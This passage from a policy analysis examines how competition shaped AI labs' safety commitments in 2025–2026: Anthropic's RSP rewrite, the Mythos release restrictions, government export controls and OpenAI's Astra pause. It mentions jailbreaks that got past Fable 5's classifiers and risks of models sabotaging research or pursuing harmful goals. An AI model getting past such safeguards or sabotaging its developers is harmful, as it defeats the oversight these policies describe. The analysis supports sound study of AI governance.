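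The disputed requirement, however, concerns use inside the company. On a literal reading, OpenAI could have sold GPT-5.3-Codex to the public on 5 February and limited its own staff's use until the safeguards were ready. Accepting the Midas Project's reading would have slowed OpenAI's work on its next model but not delayed this launch. Such a slowdown matters a great deal in a race between labs, but it would have been much the same whatever Anthropic released that week.

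The code red is no better an explanation, because Altman had planned to end it after a model release in January and had asked for work on ChatGPT rather than on coding tools. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on its own plan. It promised misalignment safeguards in April 2025 and started monitoring its staff's use of coding models around September, two months before Gemini 3. It still had no good test of autonomy when it needed one. General competition may have contributed by drawing people from safeguards to products, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

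Internal documents could change this conclusion. A 2025 draft stating the autonomy condition would support OpenAI's account of what it had always meant, while a January message weighing the safeguards against Anthropic's launch would suggest that rivalry influenced its reading of the rule. Without either, the evidence that Gemini 3 changed the launch date of GPT-5.2 does not explain why OpenAI read its rule as it did two months later.

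## Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains a pause commitment. The company announced the change, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Labs rarely blame competition so openly for weakening a promise. But Kaplan was speaking of competitors in general, not of a particular surprise release.

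### What version 2.2 required

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force since May 2025, still contained the 2023 pause commitment. GovAI quotes Anthropic's earlier description of the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

By early 2026, the pressing thresholds were those for AI research. The lower one covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" for such a model, identifying the ways it might pursue harmful goals of its own and explaining how the company had dealt with them. The higher threshold covered a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, and it required security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing the weights.

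The old policy also had an exception for rivals. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, but Anthropic widened it in version 2.0, in October 2024. After that, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic had this broad exception three months before DeepSeek released R1 and six months before OpenAI adopted one.

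### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every frontier lab should do.

| Danger | What Anthropic will do regardless of rivals | What it recommends for every lab |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
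| Helping expert-backed teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with level 4 security on RAND's scale |
| Sabotage by a model that a lab relies on heavily | Describe the risk and the monitoring in public reports | A strong argument that models will not make a later catastrophe much likelier |
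| Automating AI research | Security research, central logs, alignment tests and attacks on its own safeguards | A strong argument covering leading states, malicious employees and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage, though it guarantees neither. It makes no such prediction for new weapons, and it expects only to be ahead of the industry on automated research. Anthropic therefore now recommends the strongest security requirements, which it had previously promised to meet.

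Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its own progress publicly. By January 2027, for example, it wants its staff to find more ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. By 2 April Anthropic had met two fairly easy goals by launching some security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention.

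Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on all its public models and on any internal model that poses significantly more risk. It must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The schedule does not depend on launches, so a rival's release gives Anthropic no reason to rush a report, but Anthropic can also launch a model before the next report is finished. If the new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, Anthropic only has to publish a discussion of what has changed.

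Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into a single year. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, by which time Anthropic may have released the model.

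The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on a model unless the marginal risk argument plays a major part. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with a say in who sits on the board, must both approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic also considers the industry-wide risk high, it must compare its safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to get AI regulated. This procedure is stricter than OpenAI's for its competitor clause, but Anthropic doesn't promise to stay more protective than the careless rival.

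### Appendix A, clause by clause

Anthropic still promises to hold a model back in two situations, which it sets out in an appendix on competitors.

**Anthropic in the lead.** This clause applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will do so soon. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

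**Competitors have strong safety measures.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, it must match or exceed their protection and delay until it does. This duty does not apply if even one of those competitors can't make that argument.

Under the general upleveling clause, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. The clause doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything, but it covers all of the company's models, including those below the highly capable level.

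The appendix requires nothing when a strong competitor has weak safeguards and Anthropic has no clear lead. In the second of his posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considers this the most likely case. The old and new policies compare as follows when Anthropic has a highly capable model but its safeguards aren't ready.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
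| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until the lead is gone |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| Rivals are close and nobody knows how good their safeguards are | Pause | No duty to delay |
| A rival is over the threshold with weak safeguards | May lower its own, after admitting the danger and lobbying | No duty to delay |

The third row shows the biggest loss. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that labs know little about one another's unreleased models and internal security. Under the old policy, the pause stayed in force when Anthropic lacked this information. Now Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, which it will often lack.

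A surprise release can also end a delay that has already begun. Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in March, believes the nearest rival is a year behind, and holds the model back for six months to build its safety argument. In May a rival releases an equally capable model. Anthropic has lost its lead, so it may stop waiting with a third of the work done. It must still match its close rivals' safeguards if all of them have strong ones, but the appendix no longer requires any delay if even one does not.

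Anthropic's policy thus set out in advance how a rival's surprise release would affect its commitment. The clause is reasonable if a pause is useful only while nobody else has such a model. But a lab that expects to lose its lead at any moment has little reason to start a long delay.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic had revised the policy four times by July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), dated 2 April, added that Anthropic remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. This created no new duty, because any company is free to pause.

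Version 3.2, four weeks later, gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and required Anthropic to get its approval for the choice of reviewers. In version 3.3, in May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold now depends on whether a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom a well-funded weapons team would otherwise have to recruit.

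The least noticed change, which may matter most, is to the definition of a highly capable model. Since version 3.1, a model has counted as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain.

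Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) changed what that speed is compared with. Under version 3.1, progress had to be twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Under version 3.4, it must also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI research brings it back to the old pace, it passes the first test but fails the second. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch runaway acceleration, not a steady pace. However, the same definition decides when the two delay clauses in Appendix A apply and when outside review becomes compulsory, so all of them may now start later.

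Version 3.4 also reduced one internal check. Anthropic had promised to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular security clearance, who could object if the public version left out too much. It now promises complete copies to at least 200 employees and lightly edited ones to the rest. In the same version, it agreed to disclose every cut it makes to a public report.

### Anthropic's reasons

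Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite in its February announcement. Its thresholds were much harder to measure than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can't show whether the risk is low or high. A long laboratory trial with human participants was also inconclusive, and stronger models are already out by the time such a trial ends. Anthropic had applied the safeguards anyway, but "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument to take to governments and other labs.

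The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act on dangerous abilities when models reached its thresholds, but policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead.

Third, Anthropic doubted that any company could meet the later requirements alone. It cited RAND's finding that the highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

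Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023. He also said Anthropic had a strong incentive to find that its models had not crossed the higher thresholds, because declaring that one had would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. GovAI calls this a perverse incentive that could mislead the public about the risk. Karnofsky expects Anthropic to be more honest in its Risk Reports because admitting a danger no longer forces the company to stop.

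He is probably right, but the incentive remains, because Anthropic may still have to accept a delay or an outside review if it declares a model highly capable. Attaching no consequences to a risk assessment is the easiest way to make it honest, but it also makes the assessment less useful as a restraint.

Karnofsky also rejects the idea that a pause would inspire others to stop. He thinks some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity, and that in the current political climate Anthropic would look alarmist. He still thinks a pause by one lab could be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't trust anyone to specify them in advance.

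Most of these reasons involve competition. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one lab paused while others trained models without strong safeguards, the least careful labs would set the pace, but it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". By its own account, Anthropic was preparing for rivals to overtake it, and no rival had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

### What staff had said about the old policy

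Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy, but staff had often described the pause commitment as firm. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. In the first of the two posts, Mowshowitz reprints a 2023 exchange in which someone complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read the policy.

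Hubinger now says he was defending the clarity of the text and never claimed that it wouldn't change. That is a fair reading of his words, but it misses the critics' point. They asked when Anthropic would pause because they wanted to know what it would do, and they can't learn that from a condition the company can delete before it applies.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supports the new policy and concedes most of this. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the policy's text and many of his colleagues' statements gave "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than made sense. He called this poor judgement, including his own. Critics say that presenting the commitments as firm helped Anthropic recruit people who cared about safety and dismiss calls for stricter rules. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in such complaints but has seen few specific examples of who relied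 on which promise.

Kaplan denied that the company had made a U-turn, and said it would do as well as its competitors or better if all of them were "transparently doing the right thing". Mowshowitz objects to calling this a commitment, because Anthropic has just shown that it will withdraw a commitment when circumstances change. He credits the company with announcing the change before the old rule would have forced a pause, rather than just before a launch. He has also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real sacrifice to itself.

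### GovAI's assessment

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive as they studied it. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A lab that broke a public promise to pause would face an outcry, but one that admitted high risk in a Risk Report and defended the release would attract much less attention. A real pause would also have been a convincing warning to governments because it would have been costly.

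They were less troubled than other critics because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and the 2024 exception had already made the promise conditional. They thought that before the rewrite, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and would lower them if rivals were careless, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if it has a clear lead or its rivals raise theirs too.

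On the positive side, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish its reasoning about internal models, which no other frontier lab does in a structured way. Williams and Freund compare three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it but use the exception to avoid it, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't.

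Their comparison omits a fourth option, which was to publish the roadmap and the reports in February but keep the pause commitment until Anthropic was close to triggering it. Karnofsky considered waiting and did not think it obviously wrong. He decided against it because staff would have had to plan for two incompatible goals, only one of them achievable. Waiting would have kept some pressure on Anthropic to finish its safeguards, but would have made a later retreat more embarrassing.

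Williams and Freund also worry that other labs will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. They argue that if the whole problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be lobbying much harder for regulation than it does.

### The Frontier Compliance Framework

On 19 December 2025, two months before the rewrite, Anthropic published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53, the California law that binds large developers to their own frameworks. Anthropic was the first major lab to say how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. In it, Anthropic also describes how it protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

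The two documents only partly overlap. In version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyberattacks, and gave no reason. The compliance framework covers all three, so someone who reads only the better-known policy could wrongly conclude that Anthropic has stopped assessing them. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense rather than California's legal one.

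Critics object mainly to weak enforcement. Anthropic had built its reputation on the Responsible Scaling Policy for more than two years, and SB 53 could have made the policy's promises legally binding. Anthropic instead complied with the law through a separate document, which made it easier to rewrite the policy without legal consequences. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic chose goals over commitments in version 3.0 to avoid violating SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic answers only to itself if it misses a roadmap goal.

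There is a decent case for keeping the voluntary policy separate from the legally binding document. Lawyers tend to remove anything ambitious or candid from a binding document, and a voluntary policy can go further than the law requires. But this argument is weaker now that Anthropic has dropped the policy's most demanding promise. It is also untested whether a California court would treat the policy as legally separate.

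### Rival releases and the drafting history

Several rival models came out in the months before version 3.0.

| Date | Release | Days before version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 98 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 75 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | 19 |
| 12 February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think update | 12 |
| 19 February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 |

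The timing is weak evidence of a link. There were five releases in 98 days, about one every three weeks, so almost any date Anthropic picked would have closely followed one. There is also no report that any of them changed Anthropic's plans, as Gemini 3 changed OpenAI's. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4.6 and was doing well, and Mowshowitz thought it was arguably in the lead.

Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon that winter because it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The pause commitment governed when Anthropic could train and release a model, not what customers could do with it, so dropping the commitment would not have settled the dispute. Anthropic continued to refuse both uses. The dispute illustrates the hostile politics that Anthropic gave as a reason for the change, but nobody involved in the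 rewrite has named the dispute itself as a cause.

The drafting history suggests that work on the change began long before February 2026. Thomas says staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, and that many of them could read similar drafts for at least three months before publication. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time that January, with the policy as his main job, and says he began pushing for the change in February 2025. He calls the process long and laborious and wishes it had gone faster. Anthropic published the compliance framework while those drafts were circulating, which also fits this account.

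The reasons Karnofsky and Thomas give for the change don't support the idea that DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 caused it. They write about thresholds that nobody could measure, security that nobody could achieve and laws that never came. R1 may have added to the sense that rivals were close, but companies don't usually take 13 months to react to a shock. Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved the changes only "very recently", so the February releases could have hurried its vote, but they can't have produced a text that was largely written by then.

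Steady competition explains the rewrite much better. Kaplan cited it, and Anthropic's continued promise in Appendix A to delay when it is clearly ahead practically confirms it. Anthropic would have had no reason to keep that promise if it thought pauses were useless.

### The narrower security rule of May 2025

This kind of competition was there all along, so it can't explain why Anthropic acted when it did. An earlier, much smaller change suggests an explanation. On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

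Anthropic argued that these dangers did not call for protection against insiders. For biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. For automated research, it worried about sabotage by the model itself. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. These arguments are sensible, but Anthropic could have made them in October 2024, when it last revised the standard. It instead made the change when it was about to be required to provide the protection.

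Seven weeks before Opus 4, in version 2.1, Anthropic had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared the day news of Opus 4 leaked. "Quietly" is a little unfair, since Anthropic recorded both changes in its changelog and published a redline of version 2.2. It published no redline for version 3.0 and left several changes out of the announcement.

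Anthropic didn't mention competitors in its stated reasons for the May change. OpenAI had released o3 four weeks earlier and Google had updated Gemini 2.5 Pro the week before, but Anthropic's own launch fits the date and content of the change far better than either release.

The same may be true of February 2026. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for automating research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to produce the affirmative case. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and that requirement. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that was not strictly required, so it wasn't simply avoiding the work. Its leaders also expected models within about two years that would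 need security Anthropic could not provide without a long pause. Anthropic's own models were bringing that need closer, and would have done so even if its rivals had released nothing that month.

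## Claude Mythos and how rivals responded, spring and summer 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy and gave its staff an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The shared date fits the idea that Anthropic's own progress set the timing of the policy rewrite, though the company has not connected the two. On 7 April it announced the model but refused to release it to the public, mainly because of its cyberattack capabilities.

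Hardly anyone could buy Mythos Preview, so it could take few customers from other labs, but those labs learned from the announcement what their own next models might be able to do. If a competitor's release can ever raise safety standards at other labs, this one was more likely than most to do so.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the model's restricted release "largely" to these skills, which are as useful to attackers as to defenders. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only.

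Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it to restrict access to Mythos Preview, as the company acknowledged in a footnote. Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks were low, and that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would probably stay low even if everyone could use the model. It also judged that the model could not compress two years of AI progress into one, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. It had removed cyberattacks from the policy six weeks before, so its most conspicuous act of restraint addressed a danger the policy no longer covered. Nobody could have predicted the restriction from the policy, and Anthropic could have lifted it at any time without violating the policy.

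The launch post for Mythos Preview, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said Anthropic would not offer the model to everyone, but would try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model and hoped eventually to release models as strong as Mythos. General access to models of this class began on 9 June, 63 days after the launch, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, to a small group of vetted defenders. Fable 5 routes risky requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and the copying of AI models to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

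Whether a request is handed over depends on classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards.

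### OpenAI restricts a variant and sells the main model

Two days after the Mythos announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. This was presumably GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI released it to vetted users on 14 April. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* calls the release "a direct response" to Project Glasswing, which is doubtful because OpenAI had opened its verified-access programme in February. Anthropic's announcement may have affected the launch date, but OpenAI had already chosen this form of access.

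OpenAI also disagreed with how few people Anthropic had given access. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI objected to deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves" and promised access for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It considered its existing safeguards good enough to release its current models publicly, and expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for stronger models. It thought only models trained to be more permissive needed tighter control.

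OpenAI acted on this about nine days later by releasing GPT-5.5 to the public. Britain's AI Security Institute then found GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding. On expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.4 had managed 52.4%. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in two of ten attempts, which only one model had done before.

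OpenAI kept guardrails on the public version, so ordinary customers didn't necessarily get all of that ability. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes a version with fewer guardrails for approved defenders and a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for those who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI thus offered its permissive models only to selected users, though to a larger group than Anthropic's, and did not restrict access to its main model.

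| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations, for cyber defence only |
| 8 April | Meta's Muse Spark | Anyone, in Meta's app and website; selected partners, in their own software |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security firms, organisations and researchers |
| About 23 April | GPT-5.5 | The public |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
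| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public, with risky requests going to a weaker model |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | A small group of vetted defenders |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies with government approval |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | The public |

By June Anthropic had much the same arrangement as OpenAI, with a safeguarded model for everyone and a less restricted one for people it had vetted. There is no evidence that GPT-5.5 led Anthropic to do this, and the work on classifiers supports Penn's explanation. But once a comparable model was on sale, withholding Mythos prevented less harm than before. Anthropic soon argued, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that its safeguards reduced the model's risks to roughly those of models already in use across the industry. It was opposing a recall, not justifying the launch, but in 2023 it had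 refused to use other companies' models as a baseline.

### Meta's new framework

Meta released Muse Spark and a new safety framework on 8 April, one day after Anthropic's announcement. Neither can have been a reaction to Mythos unless Meta had heard about it well beforehand. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the changes. The company now assesses the risk of losing control of a model as well as the risks from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. It tests models before and after adding safeguards and promises Safety & Preparedness Reports that explain each decision to release.

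Zhu traced 49 commitments from Meta's old framework. Meta left 25 materially unchanged, strengthened 13, and weakened or removed 11. It also added 57 new ones, more than any other developer added in a single revision. Less than half of Meta's changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with three-quarters across all developers in the study. These figures don't show how much stricter the framework is overall, because a promise to publish a report counts the same as a promise to hold back a model.

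Meta's own list of changes had only seven items. Zhu found that the list did not fully announce 54 of the 81 changes. Zhu's percentages imply that about 42 of those 54 were new commitments, which Meta could have publicized to its credit, and about six were among the 11 changes that weakened commitments.

The Meta (2026) safety report on Muse Spark is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. Either Meta published it late, as Google and OpenAI had done with theirs the year before, or this is a revised copy. Muse Spark 1.1 was a stricter test of the framework in July. Meta found that without safeguards the model reached its "high risk" threshold, though not for loss of control. In its evaluation report, Meta (2026) concludes that the safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and it released the model. The framework is supposed to work this way, but Meta assessed its own safeguards.

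Less is known about how the other two large labs, Google and xAI, responded. Google was both a partner in Project Glasswing and a competitor. Only the timing links its April framework revision to Mythos, and there is no sign that Google restricted one of its own models to match. xAI loosened its commitments in June by removing its numerical limit on lying.

### Marketing or a shortage of chips

Within three days of the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts were dismissing the cautious releases. It is easy to read the restriction as marketing, because a model too dangerous to sell gets a lot of attention, and two months later Anthropic was selling the model's successor at twice the price of its Opus models. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, also cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as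 well with more help from its user.

Anthropic had grounds for its concern, though. Government testers at the AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier ones and significantly better at multi-step attacks. Willison, who could not use the model, thought the risks were credible and the delay was reasonable. These assessments make Anthropic's stated reason believable, but it may also have welcomed the publicity.

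Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. When subscribers regained access to Fable 5 in July, they could spend only half their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to pay for it separately. The word "largely" in the system card allows for a second reason like this.

But a lab short of chips can raise its price or cap usage, as Anthropic did that summer. It doesn't need to limit its customers to defensive security work or move staff onto classifiers. The model's danger explains the form of the restriction better than a chip shortage does, though the shortage may have made the decision easier. Internal capacity forecasts from March would show how much the shortage mattered.

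### The June order and the limited release of GPT-5.6

The April restrictions were voluntary. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. An unnamed senior official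 blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said its conduct had damaged trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

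Ten days after the order, OpenAI had released an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber that rivalled Mythos. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) notes that the release drew little political reaction and raises the question of what had really triggered the order against Anthropic. OpenAI's model went only to vetted users, whereas Fable 5 was public. Even so, other labs could have concluded that advertising the danger of their models attracts more official attention, which would discourage them from copying Anthropic's candour.

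Within days, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. It was the first such request to an American company before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to the order against Anthropic. But such a request is hard to refuse while a rival's best models are offline by government order, and OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and OpenAI scheduled the public release for 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

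In April, OpenAI sold its main model to the public even though Anthropic was withholding one of similar ability. In June, OpenAI held back its main model for 13 days because the government asked it to.

### What other labs were willing to copy

Unlike an ordinary release, Mythos Preview did not give other labs more to lose by delaying their own models. But Anthropic's restriction on access left a lot of demand unmet, and the first rival to sell an equally capable model could meet it. OpenAI began selling one after about 16 days. A lab that holds back alone gives its competitors a reason not to follow, and that reason is strongest when they are only a few weeks behind.

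Both companies ended up requiring identity checks for their least guarded models. These checks cost a lab little, because few customers need such a model and the lab can keep selling the ordinary version to everyone else. OpenAI had also built most of its system before Mythos, so it had little left to copy. Holding back a main model costs far more, and no large competitor is known to have done so voluntarily in response to Mythos. For Amodei's "Race to the Top" to make rivals hold back their main models, customers or recruits would have had to punish OpenAI for selling GPT-5.5, and there is no report that they did.

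Cooperation increased after the June order. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, and began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack and how easy it is to find. The scale requires little of each company and could protect all of them from another sudden order.

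Even this scale would partly depend on what rivals release. A jailbreak scores low for added ability if existing tools, including other companies' models, can already do the same thing. As publicly available models get better at hacking, the same jailbreak will score lower, even if it helps an attacker as much as before.

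## Labs that held back: OpenAI's Astra pause and Anthropic's training delay, August to December 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Two months later it slowed work on its next model, Astra, under a rule in its own safety framework. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and called the delay voluntary. Both companies were in a close race at the time, so these delays are the strongest evidence against the idea that competition always weakens safety commitments.

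### What OpenAI paused

The first stoppages followed the breach at Hugging Face in July and were unrelated to Astra's rating. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. The pause covered some of Astra's training.

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability for cyberattacks under the framework. A model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

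OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet a stricter set of security controls and let the rest continue. *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns* (Paganini, 2026) calls this the first time an AI lab publicly announced slowing a model's development because of cybersecurity concerns.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks |
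| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused the Astra work that fell short of the new controls |
| 18 August | Still had its largest planned training run and much other Astra work on hold; announced a rewrite of its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release |
| By 11 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

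OpenAI's longest hold was on a large run, and the company gave an end date for it but no start date. If OpenAI stopped the run right after the July breach, the hold lasted at least four weeks. The run was meant for future versions of Astra, so stopping it delayed a successor more than the model OpenAI was about to sell. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

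In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It quantified only one part of this, the monitoring of the models, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

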